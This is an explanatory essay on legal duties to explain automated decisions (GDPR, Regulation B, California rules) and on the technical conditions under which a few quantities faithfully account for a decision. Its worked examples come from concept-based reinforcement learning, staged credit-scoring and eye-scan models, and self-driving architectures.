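In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which companies may automate decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to automated ones. The draft would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. These changes would give lenders more freedom to automate decisions, but not a general exemption from explaining them.

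That proposal is not law. The Commission published it in the same package as the AI Omnibus, but lawmakers split off the AI part and passed it first, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the rest on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

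The firm's summary of the member states' position doesn't mention Article 22, but it does mention simpler rules for handling "unfounded or excessive" requests from individuals. These rules could also affect explanations, since people like CK get them by making an access request.

### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long required American lenders that refuse a credit application to either state the reasons or tell the applicant that he or she can request them. This duty applies whether a loan officer or an automated system makes the decision.

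The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

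This duty only requires the lender to name the intermediate quantities. The lender can write "length of residence" without giving the number of points or the threshold, or explaining why it matters. The applicant with 5 points for her time at her address would learn what counted against her, but not that one more year would have been enough.

Choosing the principal reasons is also less simple than it sounds. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to do it for a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Here is the same applicant under both methods, with invented averages:

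| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment history | 25 | 30 | 37 |
| Level of debt | 20 | 19 | 22 |
| Time at address | 5 | 12 | 12 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 7 points short on time at her address and 5 short on payment history. Compared with everyone, she is 12 short on payment history and 7 short on time at her address. Both comparisons use the system's true subtotals, but they give different main reasons. A letter has to name both factors to avoid this problem.

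The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it warned lenders that they couldn't use a model too complex for them to give specific reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest item on the standard sample form wasn't enough if the real reason was something else, such as where the applicant shops. Circulars are guidance that the Bureau can withdraw, as it did with dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific, accurate reasons doesn't depend on the circulars because it comes from the statute and the regulation, neither of which has an exception for complex models.

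### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency adopted regulations in September 2025 that cover more than credit. They apply to "automated decisionmaking technology" that companies use for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for it.

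Companies will have to tell people in advance that they use automated decision-making technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. People will also be able to ask how the system processed their information to produce an output about them, and how the company used that output in its decision. The answer may include the parameters behind the output, which would cover the subtotals on a scorecard.

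The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them if someone who knows how to interpret the output reviews it, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This limit resembles Article 22 of the GDPR more than Article 86 of the AI Act. Companies may also withhold trade secrets. The CJEU requires them to submit the disputed details to a court first, but the regulations don't. Much of banks' data falls outside California's privacy law because a federal financial privacy law covers it, so a refused borrower will often have only Regulation B to rely on.

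### Individuals and overseers

Each individual right concerns a single decision, and most limit how much explanation the person receives. CK is entitled to a concise explanation, and a full account of the model would fail the CJEU's test. An American borrower is entitled to a few principal reasons. To satisfy these rights, a company needs to report the person's own values and, at least in Europe, may need to show what would have changed the result.

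Overseers can demand much more. A data protection authority can obtain from a company all the personal data and other information it needs, including the formula that would be useless to CK. Under the AI Omnibus, the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, can order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises, explain them and keep the relevant data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get a system's documentation through the national authority that supervises the market. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep most application records for 25 months, so an examiner can compare thousands of refusals to check whether the stated reasons fit them.

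An authority with powers like these can find out how a company calculates a factor called "stability" and how often it is wrong. Even a large collection of accurate refusal letters might not show either.

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to regulating how a system is designed, since it requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output. But neither Article 13 nor the other rules require a system to make decisions through quantities that people understand. A lender may use an opaque model if it can give specific and accurate reasons for each refusal, and whether it can is a technical question.

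## When a few quantities are enough to account for a decision

A lender may attribute a refusal to "length of residence", or a carmaker may say its car braked because contact was 1.5 seconds away. Such a reason is accurate only if the system made the decision that way. For that to be true, five conditions have to hold, and someone with access to the system can test each of them.

### Five ways a braking car can fail

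Suppose a car displays its time to contact, and its maker says that the car brakes when this number gets too low.

*Sufficiency* means that once the quantities are known, the rest of the input makes no difference to the action. Suppose a trained network is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 110 metres away, so contact is 5.5 seconds away. On a dry road the car needs about 20 metres to stop, and the network lets it coast. On ice, where the car might decelerate at only 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres, and the network brakes. The time to contact is the same in both scenes, so it can't explain why the car braked in only one. An engineer can test for sufficiency by holding the quantities fixed, changing everything else (the road surface, the light, the colour of the obstacle) and counting how often the action changes.

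A quantity has the *correct meaning* if it measures only what its label describes. Suppose the car calculates the time to contact by dividing its camera's distance estimate by its radar's closing speed, and the camera software assumes that every vehicle is 1.8 metres wide. A motorcycle 0.9 metres wide then seems twice as far away as it is. When contact is 1.5 seconds away, the display shows 3 seconds, and a car programmed to brake at two seconds doesn't brake. Comparing the display with independent measurements would expose the fault if the tests included motorcycles.

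The engineer also needs to check that the displayed number carries only the time to contact. Training might have lowered the number on icy roads because this made the car brake earlier. The number would then account for the braking on ice, but only because it also reflected the road surface and was no longer a time to contact. When a quantity carries information that its label doesn't cover, this is called *leakage*. The engineer can look for it by changing the road surface and checking that the number stays the same.

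*Causal use* means that changing the quantity changes the action in the way the explanation implies. A car fails this condition if its network outputs the displayed time to contact alongside the brake command but doesn't use that time to compute the command. An engineer can test this by setting the time to contact to 1.5 seconds on an empty simulated road and checking whether the car brakes.

*Prism* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a policy that plays the board game Go through a set of concepts. The researchers took 500 positions, replaced the concept in each with five alternatives, and measured how often the chosen move changed. They also replaced every move made under a given concept with a random legal one. For a concept labelled C16, active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. For most other concepts, it made little difference.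 Replacing the concept is the better test of causal use, because random moves in 15% of positions could lose a game whatever the concept meant.

The *last step* is *readable* if a person can follow how the quantities combine into an action. Suppose the car measures ten quantities correctly, shows them on a dashboard, and feeds them into a second network with thousands of weights. All ten affect the braking, but nobody can work out why a given combination led to a given action. A fair test is to show people the quantities from cases they haven't seen and ask them what the car will do, and what it would do if one quantity were different.

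*Coverage* means that the other four conditions hold in the situations the system will meet, including unusual ones. A car might pass all the tests in dry weather. But in heavy snow, its laser sensor picks up snowflakes a few metres ahead, so the displayed time no longer refers to any obstacle. Another possibility is that a backup routine takes over when the sensors disagree and brakes for reasons unrelated to the displayed time. The engineer has to find such conditions and repeat the tests in them, because a random sample of ordinary driving may contain none.

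### Which situations can share a description

Sufficiency has the most developed theory of the five. Researchers in reinforcement learning first studied it because a problem with fewer states is quicker to solve. A *state abstraction* sorts states into groups and treats the states in each group as the same. Concepts also group states, since every situation in which "pedestrian is crossing" is true and "road is icy" is false gets the same description.

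In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman compared five ways of forming such groups. They summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. It is safe to group states if each action has the same value in all of them, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. States that only share the same best action can't always be grouped safely. For example, the best action at two road junctions may be to drive straight on, but one is ten minutes from the destination and the other is an hour away. A system that plans its route with the two merged can't work out which junction to head for.

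Exact equality is rare in practice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow states to share a group if the values of each action are nearly equal. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to concepts. Their *abstraction error*, ε, is the largest difference that the concepts hide:

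ε = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The maximum covers every action a and every pair of states s and s′ with the same concept values. If ε is zero, the concepts include everything that matters to the choice of action. In one of the grid worlds that Abel and colleagues use, an agent earns a reward only at the top of a grid with ten rows and four columns. The column makes no difference, so ten descriptions, one for each row, can replace the forty states.

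If ε is larger than zero, the best policy for the grouped states may be worse than the best policy overall. Abel and colleagues prove that the lost value is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

from any starting state. Here γ is the number that makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. Abel and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than that.

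The proof has three steps, shown here with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9:

1. Treating nearly equal states as equal distorts the values by up to ε at each step. With later steps discounted, the distortion adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.1.
2. One action may look better than it is by this amount, and another may look worse by the same amount. A single wrong choice can therefore cost 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2.
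3. The policy may make a choice this bad at every step, which means dividing by 1 − γ again. The total is 2.

A policy that could have earned 10 is then sure to earn at least 8. *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024) extends this approach to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and an action's value also depends on what the opponent does.

### Four states and two concepts

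Raman and colleagues illustrate the problem with four states arranged in a circle. At each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays. It earns 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to stay in an odd-numbered state and move out of an even-numbered one.

Suppose the agent may know only one fact about its state, either whether the number is even or whether it is divisible by three. Knowing whether the number is even is enough. If the agent knows only whether it is divisible by three, it can recognise state 3 but must do the same thing in states 1, 2 and 4. Staying would leave it stuck in states 2 and 4, so its best option is to keep moving right until it reaches state 3. It therefore leaves state 1, where it should have stayed.

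With γ = 0.9, the policies earn the following totals:

| Starting state | Best possible | Knows "even" | Knows "divisible by three" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.07 |

The averages match the 9.5 and 9.1 that Raman and colleagues give for the two concepts.

ε is zero for "even" because states 1 and 3 have identical action values, as do states 2 and 4. For "divisible by three", the largest hidden difference is between staying in state 1 and staying in state 2. Staying in state 1 is worth 10. Staying in state 2 gives no reward now and a value of 9 from the next step on, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. ε is therefore 1.9, and the bound on the lost value is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380.

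The worst actual loss is 0.9, from state 1. The theorem's bound of 380 is uninformative here, because no policy in this world can earn more than 10.

### What so loose a guarantee is worth

Abel and colleagues point out that the bound is meaningless once it reaches the highest possible total. This happens when ε is (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.005 at γ = 0.99. A policy that acts ten times a second needs a γ close to 1 to take account of anything more than a few seconds away, so in driving the concepts would have to be almost perfect for the bound to mean anything.

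Even below that limit, the bound can be far too pessimistic. In a task where a taxi must collect and deliver passengers, Abel and colleagues used a γ of 0.95 and found that grouping states with an ε of 0.02 did not reduce performance, although the bound allowed for a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. With slightly larger values of ε, the taxi's performance dropped suddenly because the groups now left out information needed to complete the trip. The bound rises smoothly with ε, so it can't be used to predict where such a drop will occur.

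There is a limit to how much the formula can be improved. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) studies a closely related bound and constructs problems in which a small error in the description causes a loss arbitrarily close to that bound. In these problems, the policy can move to a harmless state without penalty. But that state is grouped with many states that carry high penalties, so the move appears to carry one too, and the policy accepts a penalty at every step to avoid it.

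Van Roy also shows that the result improves by about a factor of 1/(1 − γ) if each state counts towards its group's value in proportion to how often the policy visits it. The harmless state then dominates its group, because the policy spends nearly all its time there. However, this guarantee covers only the average loss over the situations that the policy visits. If a car rarely meets ice, that average could be very low even if the policy is disastrous on ice. Van Roy adds that no known algorithm is sure to find values that fit this weighting.

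The bound is therefore useful mainly as a guide to design, not as a safety certificate. It proves that restricting a policy to concepts need not reduce performance when ε is zero, and it explains why small errors can build up over a long sequence of actions. But an overseer would struggle to calculate ε, because it depends on the values of the best possible policy, which nobody knows for real traffic. An estimate from recorded drives will be too low if the worst pair of situations isn't in the recordings. The overseer would learn more by running the policy with and without the restriction and comparing the results.

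### Choosing concepts by what they distinguish

Designers usually choose concepts by hand, train a policy, see how it performs and try again. One of Raman and colleagues' tasks has 44 candidate concepts and room for 11, which gives more than seven billion possible selections. They prove that finding the best selection is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is sure to do it quickly when there are many candidates.

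Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts from an ordinary policy trained without concepts. It runs this policy, collects the states it passes through and estimates the value of each action in them. For every pair of states, it measures how far apart their action values are and checks whether the policy acts differently in them. It then looks for a set of concepts, up to a fixed number, that minimizes the total difference in action values between states with the same description. The set must also distinguish at least 75% of the pairs in which the policy acts differently, though the algorithm lowers this figure if no set can reach it. Finally, the researchers train a new policy that receives only the chosen concepts.

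Raman and colleagues prove that one version of DRS finds the selection with the smallest ε. That version drops the 75% requirement and adds a constraint that makes the algorithm handle pairs strictly in order of their difference in value. They found the constraint too strict in practice, and it made performance worse in one of the two tasks where they tried it. Their main experiments used a different version, which adds up the hidden differences, so it could accept one pair with a very large hidden difference in exchange for many small improvements elsewhere. The results of those experiments are evidence that the general idea works, but the proof doesn't cover the version they used.

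The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), fetching a key to open a door (MiniGrid), two Atari games (Pong and Boxing), and giving insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Most of the concepts were thresholds on measured features, such as whether a speed was above a certain value. Each policy could use a quarter of the candidate concepts. The researchers compared DRS with choosing concepts at random, choosing those that vary most, and choosing them one at a time by how well they explain the action values.

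When the policy received the true value of every concept, DRS did best in four of the five tasks. Its reward exceeded that of the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in the insulin task, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. In MiniGrid, DRS consistently chose concepts about which way the agent was facing, which are needed to predict the effect of moving forward. Two of the simpler methods left these concepts out.

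The researchers also tried DRS on a standard set of bird photographs, for which people had narrowed 312 concepts to 112. DRS picked the same 112, but so did the simple method of choosing the concepts that vary most. This result supports automatic selection in general more than it supports DRS.

### Wrong concepts and corrected ones

In a real system, another network has to predict the concepts from images or sensor data, and it makes mistakes. Raman and colleagues varied both the number of concepts and the accuracy of the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 100, a CartPole policy with two concepts never scored above 38, and one whose concept predictions were 85% accurate never scored above 43. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the score was 77. More accurate predictions mainly made training faster, while more concepts raised the score a policy could eventually reach. The accuracy needed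 depends on the task. An accuracy of 95% gave a score of 93 in MiniGrid but was too low for good results in Pong or the insulin task.

Even when concept predictions are near-perfect on average, an adversary who chooses where the errors fall can provably produce the largest possible ε. The adversary takes the two states whose action values differ most and, in one of them, flips every concept that distinguishes it from the other, so that both states have the same description.

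In the four-state example, a single mistake raises ε from zero to 1.9. Suppose the agent knows whether its state is even, which was all it needed, but mistakes state 1 for an even number. It can now distinguish only state 3 from the others, just as if it had known only whether its state was divisible by three. In a world with thousands of states, one such mistake would hardly affect the measured accuracy.

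A second version of the algorithm, DRS-log, takes the accuracy of each prediction into account and assumes that errors are independent. If they are, and predictions are 95% accurate, two states that differ in a single concept still look different about 90% of the time. Real errors aren't adversarial, but they do cluster, which breaks the assumption. For example, snow on a camera can spoil the predictions for every concept that depends on the camera at once.

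One advantage of concepts is that a person can correct them. If the system wrongly labels the door as closed, the operator can change that value and rerun the policy. Raman and colleagues simulated such corrections by making a random half of the concepts perfectly accurate. In three of the four tasks, they first trained the system for less time so that there would be more errors to correct.

After the corrections, policies with concepts chosen by DRS earned 87% more than the best alternative in MiniGrid and 40% more in CartPole, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing. These figures compare methods of choosing concepts, and DRS was already ahead before any correction. The researchers report the gain from the corrections themselves for CartPole, where it was smaller, at 7% with half of the concepts corrected and 30% with three-quarters. A computer made all the corrections without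 error. Human operators would need time to notice wrong values and would sometimes change correct ones.

### Enough for a good policy, or for the policy in use

The theory of state abstraction is about whether a good policy could make decisions from certain quantities alone. Explaining a decision requires knowing whether the policy in use actually does so, and either can be true without the other.

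Time to contact fully accounts for the braking under the handwritten two-second rule, so an explanation based on that quantity alone is faithful. The rule is still a bad policy, because braking well on ice requires more information than time to contact.

The opposite case, where the quantities are enough for a good policy but the network uses something else, is harder to spot. Distance, speed and road grip may be enough for an excellent braking policy, with an ε close to zero. A carmaker might show this and then use the three quantities to explain what its trained network does, even though the network may be reacting to the brake lights of the car in front. ε depends on how much the actions are worth, so it would be the same whether or not the network used the brake lights.

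Raman and colleagues avoid this problem by training a new policy that takes only the concepts as input. Their method wouldn't justify using the same concepts to explain the original policy. DRS may give both states the same description in up to a quarter of the pairs where the original policy acts differently, and sometimes in more. The concepts can't account for the difference in those pairs.

The two questions also need different standards. Results summarised by Walsh and colleagues show that a planner shouldn't merge two junctions merely because driving straight on is best at both. Merging them is harmless when describing a finished policy, because "it drives straight on at both junctions" is true however far each is from the destination. The right test for the policy in use is to fix the quantities, vary the rest of the input and look for changes in the action. Someone like CK, who has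 a right to an explanation of the procedure actually applied, needs the result of this test. A safety regulator needs test results for both questions.

### Adding quantities or choosing better ones

A policy that fails the test of sufficiency usually needs more information. Adding a concept can never increase ε, because it can only split groups of states into smaller ones. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which deals with several agents acting together, goes much further than Raman and colleagues in adding information. It adds a training objective that favours concepts from which another network can reconstruct the entire state. Concepts that fully achieved this would be sufficient for any policy, but they would also have to include details that don't affect the decision, such as the colour of the obstacle a car is braking for.

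Using more concepts makes the last step, from concepts to action, harder to read. Three true-or-false concepts have eight combinations, so someone can write the action for each on a small card. Eleven concepts have 2,048. Many combinations never occur, but in Pong, which had 228 candidate concepts, Raman and colleagues still counted 1,951 different combinations in 200,000 steps. They assume that more concepts make a policy harder to understand, which is plausible, but they didn't test this on people.

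How the system passes on the concepts also matters. In the experiments with imperfect predictions, the policy received each prediction as a score rather than as true or false, which preserves more information. Even with three concepts, a card with eight rows would no longer describe such a policy exactly, because the policy could act differently when a door is "probably open" than when it is "certainly open". The scores could also carry information unrelated to doors.

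Sometimes a designer can avoid the trade-off by choosing a better quantity. For a stationary obstacle, the car could calculate the fraction of its available braking force that it needs to stop in time, which is speed² / (2 × distance × the maximum deceleration on that road). At 20 m/s and 110 metres, it needs 19% on the dry road and 91% on the ice, so a threshold of, say, 60% would make the car coast in the first scene and brake in the second. The two-second rule treats 30 metres at 20 m/s and 60 metres at 40 m/s alike, but on a dry road the car needs 68% of its braking force in the first case and 136% in the second, which means it can't stop in time.

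One number now replaces three, and the rule is still a single line. But the number depends on an estimate of the road's grip, which a driver can't check through the windscreen as easily as a distance. If the car mistakes ice for wet asphalt, the percentage will be wrong and won't show why, so an investigator would need the car to record the grip estimate separately.

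## Systems built in inspectable stages: credit scores, eye scans and self-driving cars

In a system built in stages, one part produces a quantity that people can check, and the next part uses it to make a decision. A car built this way might record its estimate of the road's grip separately from its brake command. Designers have also built credit scores, medical systems and complete driving systems in stages.

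At 20 m/s on ice, 110 metres from a stationary obstacle, the car needs 91% of its available braking force to stop in time. This is above the 60% threshold, so it should brake. Suppose its camera software mistakes the ice for wet asphalt, on which the car could decelerate at 5 m/s². It then calculates that it needs only 36% and coasts. An investigator can replace the recorded grip with the true one and rerun the last step. If the car now brakes, the grip estimate was at fault. If it still coasts, the braking step is faulty, whether or not the grip estimate was also wrong.

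Stages also pass errors on. The braking rule receives only a number for the grip, so it can't detect an error in that number. If three stages are each right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, and any one mistake spoils the decision, the chain is right only 86% of the time. Real chains can do better. The mistake about the ice would be harmless if the obstacle were a kilometre away, and designers can train a later stage on an earlier stage's real output so that it learns to allow for the earlier stage's usual mistakes.

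### A credit score made of ten smaller ones

In 2018 FICO, an American credit-scoring company, challenged researchers to build an explainable model of loan default. It supplied about 10,000 credit applications from homeowners, with 23 features for each and a record of whether the applicant had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Chen, Lin and colleagues responded with a "two-layer additive risk model", described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018).

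The model's features were sorted by hand into ten groups of one to four. "Delinquency", for example, covers late payments, and "TradeOpenTime" covers the length of the credit history. For each group, the model calculates a subscore, the probability of default based on that group alone. It then combines the ten subscores into a final probability.

The simplest group contains a single feature, the "external risk estimate", which is itself a summary of other risk markers. The model gives points for it as follows:

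| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---:|
| 81 or more | −1.094 |
| 76–80 | −0.326 |
| 71–75 | 0.269 |
| 64–70 | 1.017 |
| 63 or less | 1.799 |

An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets 1.799 points. The model adds a constant and turns the total, x, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Chen, Lin and colleagues show a subscore of 81.9% for an applicant who appears to be in this band, which implies a constant of about −0.29. With the same constant, an estimate of 72 would give a subscore of about 49%.

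In the second layer, the model multiplies each subscore by a weight, adds the ten products and another constant, and applies the same formula again. For one demonstration applicant, the total is 2.99, which the formula converts to a risk of 95.2%. The largest contributions to that total are 1.973 from Delinquency and 1.947 from TradeOpenTime. If the Delinquency contribution fell to zero, the total would be 1.01 and the risk 73%. If both fell to zero, the risk would be 28%. A lender that refuses anyone above 50% could truthfully give late payments as the main reason, but it would still refuse this applicant even with a perfect payment record.

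The model also lists the four most important factors for this applicant. Two concern late payments, and the other two are that the average age of the applicant's accounts is 48 months or less and that it is 69 months or less. The last two are separate terms in the calculation, but a borrower would see them as one reason.

The final risk depends only on the ten subscores, so sufficiency and causal use hold by construction. Anyone with a calculator can work through the last step. The designers also did not allow negative weights, so a higher subscore can never lower the final risk.

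Each subscore has a clear meaning because the designers fitted it separately to predict default. If they had trained both layers together, a subscore might have come to differ from what its group of features suggests when this improved the final prediction. On FICO's data, a version that balanced clear subscores against the accuracy of the final prediction gave almost identical results. The external risk estimate is harder to explain. If it is wrong, the model shows that it raised the applicant's risk, but only whoever calculated it can explain why it is so low.

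### What the subscores cost in accuracy

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compared the model with a range of opaque ones, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They gave the rivals the data in two forms, the original features and the same features cut into intervals like those in the table above. The figures are the percentages of applicants classified correctly, averaged over ten tests:

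| Model | Features in intervals | Original features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two-layer model with subscores | 73.8 | – |
| Same design without subscores | 73.6 | – |
| XGBoost | 73.2 | 70.9 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1 | 68.4 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2 | 67.4 |
| Random forest | 69.7 | 67.9 |

The lead over XGBoost is small compared with the variation between tests, which was about two points. The subscores did not reduce accuracy, but the intervals seem to matter more for it, because the opaque models improved when they received the features in intervals.

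The data made this easier than it will often be, because each of the 23 features already meant something to a lender. Chen, Lin and colleagues say that most methods perform about equally well on data of this kind. Every model misclassified more than a quarter of the applicants, in a group where about half defaulted. The result is good evidence against assuming that a credit model must be opaque to be accurate. It is much weaker evidence about images, where individual pixels mean nothing and the first stage has to work out the meaningful quantities from them.

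### A map of the retina

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) built such a first stage at the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and described it in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. Their system analyzes optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the back of the eye.

One neural network turns the scan into a map that labels each point as one of 15 classes, including types of healthy tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. The team trained it on 877 scans, labelling only about three of the 128 slices in each scan by hand. A second network uses the map to suggest diagnoses and one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. The team trained it on 14,884 maps produced by the first network, so it could learn from that network's mistakes.

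The researchers tested the eye-scan system on 997 other patients, using later medical records to establish the right referral. It got 55 wrong, or 5.5%. The best two of eight human experts got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong from the scans alone, and five of the eight came close to the system when they could also see a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

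The team also trained a network to go straight from the scan to the referral. It got 5.5% wrong too, so drawing the map first did not change accuracy.

The map helped the team adapt the system to scans from another manufacturer's machine. At first, the system got 46.6% of 116 referrals wrong. The maps showed that the first network had mislabelled unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of retina. The maps from the system's five versions of this network also differed strongly from one another. The team labelled 152 scans from the new machine and retrained the first network, leaving the second unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116. Without the intermediate map, the team could not have located the problem this way, and adapting the system would probably have required new scans with confirmed referral decisions.

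A clinician can compare the map with the scan but can't follow how the second network gets from the map to a diagnosis, even though the referral depends on the most urgent diagnosis found. The map also gives each point a single label, and De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing some other diseases may need information that such a map leaves out.

### The eye system outside the hospital

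Between 2021 and 2023, a trial called HERMES tested the system on scans from optometry practices in the UK. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, report that the system could process scans from only 204 of the 396 participants. Some practices used machines that the system didn't support, and many images had the wrong size or format.

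Among the people whose scans it could process, the system recommended referral for 96% of those who needed one, but also for 80% of those who didn't. The 80% figure is uncertain because few participants needed no referral. The system identified 74% of the people who needed urgent referral and correctly ruled it out for 90% of the others. It did worse than hospital specialists who reviewed scans remotely, and about as well as the optometrists.

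The stages help explain the unnecessary referrals. In *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, a longer report on the trial, Sharma and colleagues also judged the system by its own preset rules for which conditions to refer. By those rules, everyone it referred needed referral. Many of its mistakes were therefore disagreements with the clinicians about when to refer, and changing the rules might fix some of them without retraining either network. The clinicians also knew the patients' histories and preferences, while the system had only the scans.

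That can't be the whole explanation, since the system detected only 68% of the diagnoses that the clinicians made. The researchers also added the comparison with the preset rules afterwards, so it is more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for drawing firm conclusions.

Systems with a narrower task have done better. A trial in Hong Kong and elsewhere tested one that looks only for diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina. According to HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026), the system reduced unnecessary referrals and was no worse than standard practice. The trial tested how useful the system was in screening and did not examine whether building it in stages would help.

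### Three ways to build a driving system

A traditional self-driving system is a chain of modules. The perception module finds other road users and draws boxes around them, the prediction module forecasts their paths, and the planning module chooses a path for the car. The planning module receives only what the earlier modules pass on. If the car hits a cyclist, an investigator can check whether the perception module found the cyclist, whether the predicted path was right, and what the planning module would have done with correct inputs.

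At the other extreme is a single network from sensors to steering and braking, such as PilotNet or the Tesla network that Elluswamy described.

UniAD, presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), falls between the two. It has separate parts for detection, tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning, but its designers trained them together to produce a good plan. The parts communicate through "queries", lists of numbers whose content the network learns. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues say the central difference between jointly trained modules and traditional ones is that they pass on internal features instead of boxes and paths.

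The information that reaches UniAD's planner can therefore differ from a box on its display. The network can produce a box from its internal features, but those features may also contain details the box doesn't show, such as a flashing indicator.

Research has largely followed UniAD's approach, and a review, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls it a conceptual turning point. But the original evidence was limited. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD's developers had tested it only "open-loop", by comparing its plans with recorded driving. In such a test, the car never has to handle a situation caused by its own small steering errors.

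### Whether the plan depends on the display

If a car with traditional modules outlines a pedestrian on its dashboard and then brakes, the detection is usually part of the reason it braked. In newer designs, whether the detection played a part depends on how the components are connected.

UniAD's planner can still attend to objects that its detector has missed, according to the slides for *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. This is good for safety, because a missed detection need not cause a crash. But the car might slow down for a vehicle that its display doesn't show, so the displayed detections are not enough to explain the plan.

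*PARA-Drive* (2024) goes further and runs perception, prediction and planning in parallel. It reports that this design is nearly three times as fast and no less interpretable. But because the planner runs at the same time as the detector, it can't use the finished detections, which are side outputs.

Many self-driving systems that learn by imitating human drivers also output detections, depth estimates or maps of the scene. Producing these outputs during training helps the network learn useful features, but Chen, Wu and colleagues found that in most cases the outputs have "no explicit impact on final driving decisions". A few systems do use them, but only for an extra safety check.

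Their example of a car at a red light illustrates the danger. The waiting car has been stationary for many frames, and in the network's training data a stationary car nearly always stays stationary. The network can therefore learn to hold the brake because the car's speed is zero. If it also displays "red light", the display is correct, but the car may fail to move off when the light turns green.

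Some learned systems plan from quantities that people can read. They generate many possible paths, give each a penalty and choose the path with the lowest. In P3, the penalty depends on rules about comfort and traffic and on a predicted map of which parts of the road other objects will occupy. An engineer can add an object to the map, recalculate the penalties and see whether the car would choose another path. In a parallel system, deleting a box from the display would change nothing, because the planner doesn't use the display. The engineer would instead have to alter the network's internal activity, as Jeon and colleagues did, and it is harder to be sure what such a change means.

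### Driving systems that write their reasons

Developers have also been adding language to driving systems. *ALN-P3* (2025) aligns language with perception, prediction and planning, and *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines language and driving actions in one model. Such systems can produce a sentence like "slowing because the van ahead is pulling out", which is easier for a passenger to follow than a set of boxes.

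The order of the steps also matters. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe an earlier system, BEEF, that produces a justification from the path it has already predicted and features from perception, so the justification can't have influenced the path. Another, ADAPT, is trained to produce the action, a description and a reason jointly, which leaves open whether the action depends on the reason. If a system writes the reason first and plans from it, the reason could affect the driving, though the planner's output might still not depend on it.

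### The case for removing the stages

Chen, Wu and colleagues argue for joint training. Separate modules are trained for different goals, so a detector trained for average precision is not specifically trained to find the one pedestrian who matters to the plan. Errors can also build up from module to module, and each module discards information that a later one might need, as when a box around a pedestrian records her position and size but not where she is looking.

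*UniTeD* (2026) offers some recent evidence for this. It compares separate perception and planning with a version that learns them together. The joint version scored 2.8 points higher on PDMS, a combined score for the quality of planned driving. *UniTeD* attributes the gain to less lost information and less accumulated error.

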